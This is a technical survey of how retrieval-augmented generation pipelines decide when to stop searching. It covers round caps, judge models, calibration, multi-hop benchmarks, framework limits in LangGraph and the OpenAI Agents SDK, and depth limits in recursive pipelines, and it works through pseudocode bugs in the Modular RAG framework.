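# Termination judges in iterative and recursive language-model pipelines

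## The retrieval loop and the judge that ends it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. The simplest systems search once. Many newer ones search, write and search again, so they need a rule for when to stop, called the termination judge. The judge can be a counter, an instruction in a prompt or a second trained model, and it affects how much computation an answer takes and how likely the answer is to be right.

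*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The retriever turned the question into a vector, compared it with the vectors of 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia, and passed the closest few to BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the system reproduced the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model answering without retrieval. The question was the only query, so the system didn't need a judge to decide when to stop.

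### Why one search can fail

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining facts from several documents. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", which requires two documents. Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. A search on the question finds its Wikipedia page, but that page does not give the place of manufacture. One has to find out first that a company called Mack Rides built it, then search for the company. The question shares almost no wording with a page about Mack Rides, so a search engine that ranks pages by similarity to the question has little chance of finding that page.

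An older experiment gives a rough idea of how much this lowers accuracy. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) tested one reading model in two settings. In the first, they gave it the two paragraphs it needed, mixed with eight irrelevant ones. In the second, the system had to find the paragraphs itself with a single search over Wikipedia. On "bridge" questions, which like the Lost Gravity one depend on something the question does not name, the share of exactly right answers fell from 43.41% to 19.76%. On questions comparing two things, it fell only from 48.55% to 43.87%, because the question usually names both. The model is long obsolete, but the gap between the two kinds of question comes mostly from the search, so a better reader would not close it.

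Trivedi and colleagues propose IRCoT, which alternates searching with reasoning, for questions like the one about Lost Gravity. It retrieves a few paragraphs using the question, has the model write one sentence of reasoning, uses that sentence as the next query, and adds the results to its collection, up to 15 paragraphs. The loop ends when a sentence contains the words "answer is" or after eight steps. A separate reading step then answers from the collected paragraphs. With a 2022 GPT-3 model, IRCoT improved F1, a word-overlap score for answers, by 7 to 13 points over one-step retrieval on three of four test sets. On the fourth, IIRC, it found 21 points more of the relevant paragraphs, but the answers did not improve. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 could already supply the facts without retrieval. Another search can therefore find relevant paragraphs without improving the answer,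 which is one reason it matters when the loop stops.

### The loop as a graph

Modular RAG, a framework from 2024, describes such systems as directed graphs, $G = (V, E)$. Each vertex in $V$ is a module, such as a query rewriter or a retriever, and each edge in $E$ carries control or data from one module to another. A plain pipeline has only forward edges. A system contains a loop if some chain of modules leads from its last member back to its first. After some module $M_i$ in the loop has run, the judge determines whether control passes to the next module, $M_j$, or returns to an earlier one, $M_k$. In the framework's notation, Judge = true means that control returns to an earlier module, and false means that it does not.

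The framework's Algorithm 5 covers the iterative pattern, in which the same steps repeat up to a maximum number of rounds $T$. In simplified notation, with the original line numbers, it runs as follows:

```
2-4   query = question;  outputs = [];  t = 1
5     while t <= T:
6         query  = rewrite(outputs, query)
7         docs   = search(last output + query)
8         output = model(outputs, query, docs)
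9         outputs.append(output)
10        if Judge(output, question) == false:
11            break
13        t = t + 1
15    answer = synthesize(outputs)
```

In the first round of the Lost Gravity example, line 6 has no earlier outputs, so the query is still the original question. Line 7 retrieves the roller coaster's page. Line 8 gives the model the query and the page, and the model writes that Mack Rides built the ride. Line 9 stores that sentence, and line 10 calls the judge. If the judge returns true, line 13 raises the counter and a second round begins. Line 6 can then form a query about Mack Rides, and line 7 attaches the previous output to it before searching. When the loop ends, line 15 assembles an answer from everything the model wrote.

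Line 8 passes on only the current round's documents, so anything found in an earlier round survives only if the model wrote it down, whereas IRCoT keeps the paragraphs themselves. Line 15 runs the same way whether the judge ended the loop or the counter ran out, so the user cannot tell whether the search was finished or abandoned. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes having enough evidence from being unable to answer reliably within the allowed rounds.

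The framework has two other looping patterns. The recursive one turns each output into new queries, building a tree down to a maximum depth. The adaptive one lets the model decide whether to retrieve in each round and when to finish.

### Two discrepancies in the pseudocode

Anyone implementing a judge from this framework will find two conflicting descriptions of its inputs. In the prose around Algorithm 5, the judge receives the current output, the earlier outputs, the current query and the retrieved documents, but in line 10 it receives only the current output and the original question.

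Suppose that in round one of the example, the model skips the manufacturer and names a country from memory. The judge in line 10 receives only the question, which asks for a country, and the answer, which is a country, so it cannot tell that none of the documents mentions where the ride was built. It could check this if it also received the documents, and with the earlier outputs it could at least detect in later rounds whether the answer had changed.

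A model can sometimes answer correctly from memory. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Sufficiency, meaning that the evidence gathered so far is enough to answer the question, is therefore different from correctness, and a judge can be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other.

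The other discrepancy concerns what "false" means. In Algorithm 5, the loop ends when the judge returns false. This agrees with the graph definition, where true means going back, but it looks backwards if the judge is taken to be testing whether the output is good enough. Algorithm 7, for the adaptive pattern, replaces Judge with isOutputAcceptable but keeps the test for false. As printed, the loop breaks when the output is *not* acceptable, which the comment beside the line confirms, so the program returns a bad answer at once and keeps searching after a good one.

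The printed rule happens to work only when Algorithm 7 classifies a round as needing no retrieval. The algorithm then sets the output to empty, which is presumably unacceptable and so ends the loop. In any round that produces an answer, the test must be reversed. The line was most likely copied from Algorithm 5 with the function renamed but the truth value unchanged. Algorithm 7 also loops while $t < T$, whereas Algorithm 5 loops while $t \le T$, so the same $T$ allows one fewer round. Neither the reversed test nor the different bound raises an error when the code runs. A function name that states the decision, such as should_continue, would prevent the reversal.

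### What the judge sees and what it can do

The state is everything the judge can see when it decides: the question, the evidence so far, and the earlier queries and answers. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, writes it as a tuple,

$$z_t = (q, C_t, h_t, a_t),$$

where $q$ is the question, $C_t$ the retrieved text accumulated by step $t$, $h_t$ the reasoning so far, and $a_t$ the action the system would take next if left alone. Luo's experiments use Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning has taught to call a search engine. Luo leaves it unchanged and adds a judge that can only accept a state early, before Search-R1 carries out its next search.

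Stopping ends the run and returns an answer. Continuing starts another round in the normal order. Going back returns the run to a stage before the point where a normal round begins. The judge in PlanRAG, a system for multi-step decision problems, can go back. It examines the results and either triggers more retrieval or returns the run to the planning stage to redo the plan. Luo's judge and the IRCoT rule can only stop or continue.

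Many judges produce a score $s_t$ and compare it with a threshold $\theta$. The run then ends at the first crossing,

$$\tau(\theta) = \min\{t : s_t \ge \theta\},$$

and if the score never crosses, the system follows its ordinary course. The word "first" makes the two possible mistakes unequal. A judge that wrongly continues gets another chance in the next round, at the price of a search. A judge that wrongly stops gets none, because the later states never come into existence. Suppose a judge wrongly says stop in 5% of the states where the evidence is still lacking, and suppose its errors are independent. On a question with three such states before the evidence is complete, it stops too soon about 14% of the time ($1 - 0.95^3$). Errors on the same question probably go together, which would lower the figure. Still, a judge's accuracy over a pile of separate states says less than one might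 expect about the runs it will produce.

### The test sets

Most experiments on stopping use three collections of multi-hop questions built on Wikipedia, and how they were built affects what a stopping result means.

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 questions, each from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked the sentences that support each answer. Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and judged that 6% needed only one of the paragraphs. Later critics think the problem goes deeper. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) discusses a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without learning that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. When a judge stops after one hop on a question like that, a correct answer reflects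 luck rather than good judgment.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the general point with a simple model. If a system performs each step correctly with probability $p$, it completes all $k$ steps with probability at most $p^k$. A shortcut that jumps to the last step succeeds with some probability $r$, which does not shrink as $k$ grows. At $p = 0.8$, the system completes four steps at most 41% of the time, so the shortcut is more reliable whenever $r$ exceeds 0.41.

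They built their own set, MuSiQue, to close the shortcuts. They joined single-hop questions into chains and discarded any pair whose later question a trained model could answer with the earlier answer masked out. One surviving question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which leads from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. The set has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and a model that can only do single hops scores 30 F1 points lower on them than on the older sets. A second version pairs the questions with unanswerable counterparts, on which a system should give up. By the counts in *ConRAG* (2026), the validation set has 2,417 answerable questions, of which 1,252 have two hops, 760 three and 405 four. Two-hop questions thus make up more than half of any overall MuSiQue score, so a system that stops after two rounds will score better overall than on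 the longer chains.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the third dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia text and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as subject, property and object. Each question comes with the chain of facts that leads to its answer, which is useful for checking whether a judge stopped before the chain was complete. A single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on this dataset than on HotpotQA, so it has fewer shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues object that the questions are easy for large language models because the hand-written rules behind them are limited.

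### How researchers score answers and judges

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after normalization, and 0 otherwise. Normalization lowercases the text and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. F1 gives partial credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it over the words of the predicted and the reference ("gold") answer, each treated as an unordered bag:

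$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\text{pred} \cap \text{gold}|}{|\text{pred}| + |\text{gold}|}.$$

EM marks correct answers wrong if they contain extra words, so the EM figures in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, are lower than the accuracy a more lenient grader gave the same answers. F1 can give a high score to a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the reference, which matters more for stopping. For example, one of Ho and colleagues' questions asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The correct answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A system that stops one hop early returns the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter. That answer shares five of its six words with the reference, so it gets an F1 of 0.83 and an EM of 0.

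EM and F1 can rank methods differently. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) compares the method of its title with Reflexion, which criticizes its own attempts and retries. In this test, Reflexion used the answer key to help decide when to stop. On MuSiQue with Claude Haiku 4.5, Reflexion scored higher than the other method on EM but lower on F1.

Judges need to be scored separately for calibration, which is how well their stated or computed probabilities match how often they are right. If a calibrated judge gives a set of states 0.9, nine in ten of them should be good places to stop. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the bins. Lower is better for both.

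Training can improve a judge's ranking of stopping points while making its calibration worse. Luo trained a judge based on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and tested it on 800 HotpotQA questions. Average precision, which measures how well the judge ranks good stopping points above bad ones, rose from 0.364 to 0.404, but calibration error also rose, from 0.118 to 0.291. A pipeline that treated this judge's score of 0.9 as a 90% probability would have stopped too readily. *TASR* (2026), which uses no trained controller to decide when to stop, corrects for miscalibration with a separate calibration curve for each round, fitted on 100 questions per model.

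### Where the judge sits and what it reads

In some pipelines, the working model also serves as the judge. IRCoT stops when the reasoning model writes "answer is", and in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* the model that analyses the evidence also judges whether it is sufficient. Self-RAG trains its generator to emit special tokens that call for retrieval or critique the text. This avoids the need for a second model, but the same error that leads the model to a wrong answer can also lead it to stop at the wrong time.

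A separate judge is a different model or program that inspects the state from outside. Researchers can retrain or measure it while everything else stays fixed, as Luo did with Search-R1. It uses extra computation, which a count of saved searches leaves out. A judge built for one system also does not necessarily work well in another. In a pilot on 200 questions, Luo attached the existing judge from SIM-RAG to Search-R1, and it made eight correct answers wrong and corrected none.

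Judges also differ in what they take as input. The simplest kind uses only a step counter, like the eight-step limit in IRCoT, and applies the same limit to every question. Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier that takes the question as input and assigns it no retrieval, one retrieval or several. Because the classifier chooses before the pipeline retrieves any evidence, it works as a router, and the longer runs still need a separate stopping rule.

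Other judges read the evidence. The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026) labels the accumulated text sufficient or insufficient and lists what is missing so that the next query can search for it. A judge that reads the answer looks for signs that the model has settled. The rationale, given in *TASR*, is that searches after that point change neither the prediction nor its support. Line 10 of Algorithm 5 provides enough for a crude judge of the answer, but that judge cannot compare one round with the next without the earlier outputs, and the line does not provide enough for any judge of the evidence.

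The remaining kind of judge predicts how much another round would help. Stop-RAG trains a value head, a small added component that makes this estimate from the run so far. On MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, an accurate judge of evidence returns "insufficient" after every round, so the search continues until it reaches the round limit. A judge that predicts gain can stop after the second round because a third would find nothing.

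## Fixed limits on the number of rounds

The simplest termination judge is a counter that ends the loop at a round cap the developer set in advance. It does not use the evidence or the answers, so a confident wrong answer cannot affect when the loop ends, but the counter also cannot detect when an answer is finished.

A cap used as the only judge makes every question run for the same number of rounds. A cap can also be a backstop to another judge, ending only the runs that the other judge has not already ended. IRCoT's eight-step limit is a backstop to its "answer is" rule.

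### A loop that only a counter ends

Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, built a system with no other judge. Their system, ITER-RETGEN, runs a preset number of rounds $T$. In simplified notation, round $t$ computes

$$D_t = \text{search}(y_{t-1} + q), \qquad y_t = \text{model}(D_t, q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $y_{t-1}$ the full text the model wrote in the previous round, and $D_t$ the five paragraphs closest to the two combined. The first round searches on the question alone. The system returns $y_T$, whatever the earlier outputs contained.

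One of their examples asks for the height of the player who won the 2015 Rising Star award in Australian football. The first search finds the page about the award, which names Jesse Hogan. The model adds a height of 198 cm, which the page doesn't give. Because that output contains Hogan's name, the second search finds his own page, and the model corrects the height to 195 cm. With $T = 7$, the system would still run five more rounds.

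Shao and colleagues ran up to seven rounds with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 500 questions per dataset. The accuracy below is based on the same model's grading of the answers. "Answer found" is the share of questions for which the retrieved paragraphs mention the answer.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy (%) | 65.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 72.9 |
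| HotpotQA, answer found (%) | 49.5 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MuSiQue, accuracy (%) | 38.1 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| MuSiQue, answer found (%) | 18.6 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 32.9 |

The second round brings most of the improvement, and after it the search finds almost nothing new. This doesn't show that two rounds are enough in general, because the plateau is roughly what one would expect from the test sets: each HotpotQA question comes from two paragraphs, and the MuSiQue sample contained only two-hop questions.

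Later rounds can also reduce accuracy. On MuSiQue, accuracy fell by 1.4 points between the second and fifth rounds, a net loss of seven correct answers out of 500. The drop may be due to chance, but a fixed limit of five rounds would have returned the less accurate set of answers.

The same experiment included ReAct and Self-Ask, in which the model itself decides when to stop, within a limit of five retrievals. On HotpotQA, Self-Ask called the model 3.2 times per question on average and scored 64.8%. ITER-RETGEN was already ahead after one round, at 65.5%, and scored 71.2% with two calls. On MuSiQue, Self-Ask was slightly ahead, at 42.9%. The systems use different prompts and present the paragraphs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

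### What each added search buys

Luo measured accuracy at five search budgets in August 2026, using Search-R1 on 200 HotpotQA questions. At each stage, Luo used a separate prompt to get an answer from the text collected so far, without feeding that answer back into the run. The last two columns below are calculated from the exact-match scores, and the final column assumes that every question uses its whole budget.

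| Searches allowed | Exact match (%) | Gain (points) | Extra right answers | Searches per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5 | | | |
| 1 | 34.0 | 15.5 | 31 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 9.0 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 3.0 | 6 | 33 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 100 |

A developer willing to pay for at most fifty searches per additional right answer should set the cap at three. The fourth search gains two right answers out of 200 questions, too few to distinguish from no gain. The figures are also net, so a search that corrects five answers and spoils three counts as a gain of two.

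The averages cover questions that differ widely in how much searching helps. Search-R1 answered 37 of the 200 correctly before any search, and a cap of three, used as the only judge, would run 111 searches on them. Another 106 were still wrong after four searches. Some of those may need a fifth, and others may be beyond this model or this collection regardless of the number of searches. Luo's oracle, an imaginary judge that uses the answer key to pick the best stopping point for each question, reached 51.5%. So at least nine questions were right at some earlier point but wrong after four searches, and no single cap can get them all right.

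If each round resolves one hop, a cap of two rounds stops too early for the 48% of MuSiQue's answerable validation questions that have three or four hops. A cap of four gives every question enough rounds, but two-hop questions then run two rounds longer than they need to unless another judge stops them.

Luo's numbers come from a small model. The leading models of 2026 probably know many more of these answers without searching, which would raise the first figure and leave less for the searches to add. The position of the bend in the curve therefore needs to be measured for each system.

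### Choosing the cap before the loop starts

If questions need different numbers of rounds, the cap can be set separately for each question. Adaptive-RAG (Jeong, Baek et al., 2024) does this coarsely by choosing among no retrieval, one retrieval and several. A perfect classifier of this kind would have prevented every search Search-R1 made on the 37 questions it could already answer.

The wording of a question doesn't always show how many steps it takes to answer. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" visibly contains two steps. "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" looks like a request for a single fact, but it needs two documents because the roller coaster's page omits the place of manufacture. The right cap therefore depends partly on the document collection, which a classifier that reads only the question cannot inspect.

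Most later systems, including SIM-RAG (2025), S2G-RAG (2026) and TASR (2026), make the decision inside the loop, where the judge can read the search results. Luo points out that one cannot simply reuse such a judge's training labels for a classifier like Adaptive-RAG's. The labels mark whether an existing answer is good enough, whereas the classifier has to predict how much searching a question will take before any answer exists.

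### What the frameworks count

Many developers use a counter built into a software framework, and different frameworks count different things. LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, represents a program as a graph whose nodes are functions. Its "recursion limit" counts super-steps, not recursion depth. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, while nodes that run in sequence each take their own.

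The default limit is 25 in JavaScript. In Python, LangChain raised it to 10,000 in version 1.0.6 and to 10,007 in version 1.1.4. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a reference page for the company's core Python library, still lists the default as 25, so setting the limit explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

Suppose a retrieval loop has four nodes that run in sequence to rewrite the query, search, write and judge. Each round takes four super-steps. The JavaScript default allows about six rounds, which a hard question could legitimately use up. The Python default allows about 2,500, so it will eventually stop a runaway program but does not control the cost of an ordinary one. In its troubleshooting advice, LangChain says that reaching the limit unexpectedly is a likely sign of an unintended cycle, but that complex graphs can reach it naturally.

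LangChain's `recursionLimit` counts super-steps, which are different from model calls or searches. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a successful run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. The user pawel-twardziak replied that each model call takes one super-step, as does each batch of parallel tool calls, regardless of its size. The 17 model calls and about 16 batches therefore took between 33 and 35 super-steps.

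The reply also gives a formula for the largest number of model calls $N$ that fits under a limit $L$:

$$N \le \frac{L - B_a - A_a}{B_m + A_m + 2}.$$

$B_a$ and $A_a$ count the functions the developer has attached to run once before and once after the whole agent. $B_m$ and $A_m$ count those that run before and after every model call. A limit of 50 allows 25 model calls with no functions attached, but only 16 with one function before the agent and one before each model call. A developer who adds a function to check the model's input could shorten the longest permitted search by more than a third without changing the limit.

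LangChain can also limit the number of model calls and the number of tool calls, counting parallel tool calls individually. Both limits can apply to a single run or to a whole conversation. Neither has a default value, so they do nothing until a developer sets one. The forum reply recommends basing these limits on what the product needs and setting the recursion limit to five to ten times the longest expected run, purely as protection against bugs.

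The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses the setting max_turns to cap the number of turns in a run. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a turn begins with a call to the model. If the model produces text of the required type and requests no tools, the run ends. If it requests tools, the program runs them, appends the results and begins another turn. Handing the task to a different agent also begins another turn. One turn can contain several tool calls, such as searches, so the cap does not fix the number of calls.

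CrewAI, another agent framework, has an iteration cap named max_iter. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside the limits in other frameworks and warns that developers can omit any of these limits or place them where they do not cover the repeated path.

| Limit | Unit | Default response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph recursion limit | Super-steps | Raises GraphRecursionError |
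| LangChain model-call limit | Model calls | Ends the run without an error |
| LangChain tool-call limit | Individual tool calls | Blocks further calls; the model continues |
| OpenAI Agents SDK max_turns | Turns | Raises MaxTurnsExceeded |

### Limits in tokens, time or money

Rounds are an imperfect measure of cost because later rounds can be more expensive than earlier ones. In a system like IRCoT, which keeps the paragraphs it has found, the model rereads the earlier material in every round. If the instructions and question take $b$ tokens and each round adds $d$ tokens of evidence, the model reads

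$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(b + dt) = bT + \frac{dT(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $T$ rounds. With $b = 500$ and $d = 1{,}000$, four rounds take 12,000 tokens and eight take 40,000. Doubling the cap more than triples the reading. ITER-RETGEN passes on only the current round's paragraphs, so under the same assumptions eight rounds would take 12,000. A token limit captures this difference and a round cap doesn't. A limit in money can also include search fees and the different prices of different models.

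A time limit protects the user from a long wait, but it makes results harder to reproduce, since the same question may get four rounds on a quiet server and two on a busy one. The forum reply to nirgi gives an example with a 30-second deadline. Before each model call, the code checks whether more than 30 seconds have passed since the start and, if so, ends the run with a short message. A call that starts in the 29th second still runs to completion, along with any searches it requests, so the maximum is 30 seconds plus the length of one round. A limit on total tokens checked at the same point would overshoot in the same way.

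### Telling the model how much remains

A model in a capped loop cannot take the cap into account unless the program includes it in the prompt. Otherwise, it may use its last round on a broad preliminary search. A budget-aware prompt states before each decision how much of the allowance is left, for example two searches. The model could then combine two queries or search directly for the missing fact. It could also mistakenly answer from memory to save a search it needed.

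LangChain's documentation describes a value named RemainingSteps, which lets a program using the Python version of LangGraph read how many super-steps remain before the recursion limit. The developer has to convert that number into rounds for the model to use it. LangChain's tool-call limit informs the model only after the allowed calls have run out, when a blocked search returns an error message. In either case, the program still has to enforce the cap, because the model may not follow a limit stated in its prompt.

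### Errors, partial results and forced answers

Raising an error at the turn limit is the least useful outcome for someone waiting for an answer. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the final output or the last tool result after the agent hit the limit, although it had apparently done some of the work. When the developer caught the error and tried one more tool call, the same error occurred again.

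Both toolkits offer ways to handle this error. A LangGraph program can stream its state after every super-step and keep the latest copy, so the messages and search results survive the error. It can also save checkpoints, then resume from the last one with a higher limit. According to the forum reply to nirgi, the saved state will lack the structured final answer, because the turn that writes it never ran. In the OpenAI SDK, a developer can supply a function that replaces the error with a prepared reply. OpenAI's example reply tells the user that the agent could not finish within the limit and asks for a narrower request.

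By default, LangChain's tool-call limit doesn't end the run. It blocks the excess calls but leaves the model to end the run, so the loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting blocked searches. Adding a model-call limit stops such a loop. The alternative setting, "end", stops the run and adds a message explaining why. According to LangChain's reference page, any other pending tool calls are then skipped with an explanation, but the company's general guide describes an error in that situation.

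None of these responses gives the user an answer. To force one, the program makes a final model call without search tools and instructs the model to answer from the evidence it has. IRCoT does this with its separate reading step, and line 15 of the Modular RAG pseudocode has the same effect. The call must come before the framework raises its error, so the developer must reserve part of the limit for it.

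Whether to force an answer or abstain depends on how often the forced answer would be right. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the forced answer is right with probability $p$, forcing it is better on average when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, forcing an answer is worthwhile only when $p$, the chance that it is right, exceeds one half. In Luo's data, an immediate answer matched the reference at 27.3% of the points where Search-R1 was about to search again, which gives a rough value for $p$. At that rate, forcing an answer is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.38 times as much harm as a right one does good. The figure includes interruptions at every stage of a run, so the rate for runs that reach a particular cap could be higher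 or lower.

It also relies on exact match, which rejects many good answers. On HotpotQA, Shao and colleagues' second-round outputs scored 44.1% by exact match and 71.2% by the model's grading. In one case from another dataset, exact match rejected "Netherlands" because the reference was "Dutch". They hand-checked 80 outputs on which the two measures disagreed, and the model's grade was right for 97.5% of them. More lenient grading would raise $p$ and strengthen the case for answering.

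Ordinary benchmark scores hide this choice because exact match gives zero to both an abstention and a wrong answer. A system tuned on these scores will always do at least as well by guessing, even when a user would rather be told that the search reached its limit. Any forced answer to one of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions is wrong.

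## Depth limits in recursive pipelines

A recursive pipeline breaks a question into smaller ones and applies the same procedure to each. Its passes form a tree, and a depth limit sets how many levels the tree can have. A depth limit controls computation less tightly than a cap on rounds, because a level can contain any number of questions.

### The recursive pattern line by line

Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Modular RAG*, print the recursive pattern as Algorithm 6. In simplified notation, with the original line numbers, it runs as follows:

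```
2-3   queries = {question};  k = 0
4     while queries is not empty and k < K_max:
5         next = {}
6         for q in queries:
7             docs   = search(q)
8             output = model(q, docs)
9             new    = derive_queries(q, docs, output)
10            for n in new:
11                if n not in next and n not in queries:
12                    next.add(n)
16        queries = next
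17        k = k + 1
19    answer = synthesize(output)
```

In the Lost Gravity example, the first level contains only the original question. As in Algorithm 5, the first pass finds that Mack Rides built the ride. Line 9 then derives a question about where Mack Rides builds its rides, which becomes the second level. The second pass finds the country and derives no further questions, so the query set is empty and the loop ends. With a depth limit of one, the loop would have ended before the second pass.

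This code uses a loop instead of a function that calls itself. The loop finishes each level before starting the next, so the searches on a level can run in parallel. When they do, the waiting time depends on the number of levels, while the cost depends on the number of passes.

In Algorithm 6, the function in line 9 also acts as the termination judge, because a branch ends when the function returns no new queries. The function receives the current query, the documents and the output, but not the original question or the results of other branches, so it cannot detect that another branch has already found the answer.

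Before the depth limit, the run ends only if every branch on a level ends, so a single mistaken "continue" keeps it going, whereas in a loop with a first-crossing rule a single mistaken "stop" ends the run too soon. Suppose none of the 27 queries on a level needs a follow-up, but line 9 has a 5% chance of wrongly proposing one for each query. If the errors are independent, another level starts about 75% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{27}$), although it will usually be small.

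The printed version also discards most of its results. Line 8 overwrites the previous output on every pass, and line 19 builds the answer from the last one. This does no harm in the Lost Gravity example, where each level has one query and the last output contains the country. In a tree of 40 passes, however, the answer would depend on only one output. Algorithm 5 appends each output to a list, and Algorithm 6 needs to do the same.

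### The cost of one more level

If every pass produces $b$ new queries, with $b > 1$, a run of $K$ levels takes

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{K-1} = \frac{b^K - 1}{b - 1}$$

passes. With three new queries each, four levels need 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 passes, and five levels need 121.

| New queries per pass | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
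| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 |

When each pass produces one query, the tree is a chain and the depth limit is the same as a round cap. In wider trees, the number of queries per pass affects the total number of passes as much as the depth does. With five levels, cutting the queries per pass from three to two reduces the total from 121 passes to 31, a larger reduction than removing a level would give.

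When $b = 3$, the bottom level accounts for about two-thirds of the passes. With four levels, its 27 passes derive up to 81 further queries that never run, because line 4 ends the loop first. Skipping line 9 on the last level would avoid this wasted work without changing the answer.

To set a firm limit on compute, a pipeline has to count passes across the whole recursion tree. Hugging Face's *REPL Environment for OpenEnv*, the documentation for a tool that runs recursive pipelines, lists separate settings for maximum depth, total child runs, children per batch and time allowed per child.

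### Queries that come back

Line 11 checks for duplicates, but it compares a new query only with queries at the current level and the next one. Suppose query A is "Who built Lost Gravity?" The answer, Mack Rides, leads to query B, "Which rides did Mack Rides build?" The list of rides includes Lost Gravity, which leads back to A.

On the first level, the current set is {A}, so B passes the check. On the second, the current set is {B} and the next set is still empty, so A passes too, although the program has already answered it. The two queries then alternate until the depth limit, so with a limit of ten, the program runs each five times. The check would catch A leading directly to A, or two branches proposing the same query for the next level, but it misses any cycle of two or more steps.

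The fix is to keep a set of every query the program has accepted at any level and check new queries against that set in line 11. The example would then end after two passes. Comparing exact text still misses rewordings such as "Which company made Lost Gravity?" A model can keep producing new wordings indefinitely, so the depth limit is still necessary.

### Tree of Clarifications

Gao and colleagues' example of recursive retrieval is Tree of Clarifications, a 2023 system for ambiguous questions such as "Who won the World Cup?", which could refer to several sports and many years. The system makes the question the root of a tree. At each step, it re-ranks the retrieved paragraphs against the current query and adds a more specific version of the question as a node. It stops when it reaches a maximum depth or number of valid nodes, then combines the valid nodes into one long answer.

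The node limit controls the size of the tree, which a depth limit alone does not. However, the node limit counts only valid nodes, so if new clarifications keep being invalid, the count does not rise and the depth limit has to end the run.

### Recursive language models

In a recursive language model (RLM), the model itself writes the code that splits up the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab developed the method in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) for prompts too long for a model to read at once. A program stores the prompt as a variable in a REPL ("read-eval-print loop"), here a Python session that keeps its variables between blocks of code. The main model, called the root, initially sees only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and first few characters. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other models. The program runs the code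 and shows the root a shortened version of the printed output, and the root then writes the next block.

In one example, GPT-5 had to answer a multi-hop question about the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival, using 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens. It wrote code to search for keywords such as "festival" and the names of local dishes, found a promising document, and sent it to a sub-model, which named the winner. GPT-5 made two more sub-calls to check the details and the form of the name, then returned the correct answer. The run cost about eight cents.

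Zhang and colleagues count the root as depth 0. At a maximum depth of 1, the root can call ordinary models, which return text but cannot run code or make calls of their own. At depth 2, a sub-call can start another RLM with its own REPL. Their software library defaults to a maximum depth of 1 and a limit of 30 iterations (*Using the RLM Client*). *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026) still uses depth-1 sub-agents.

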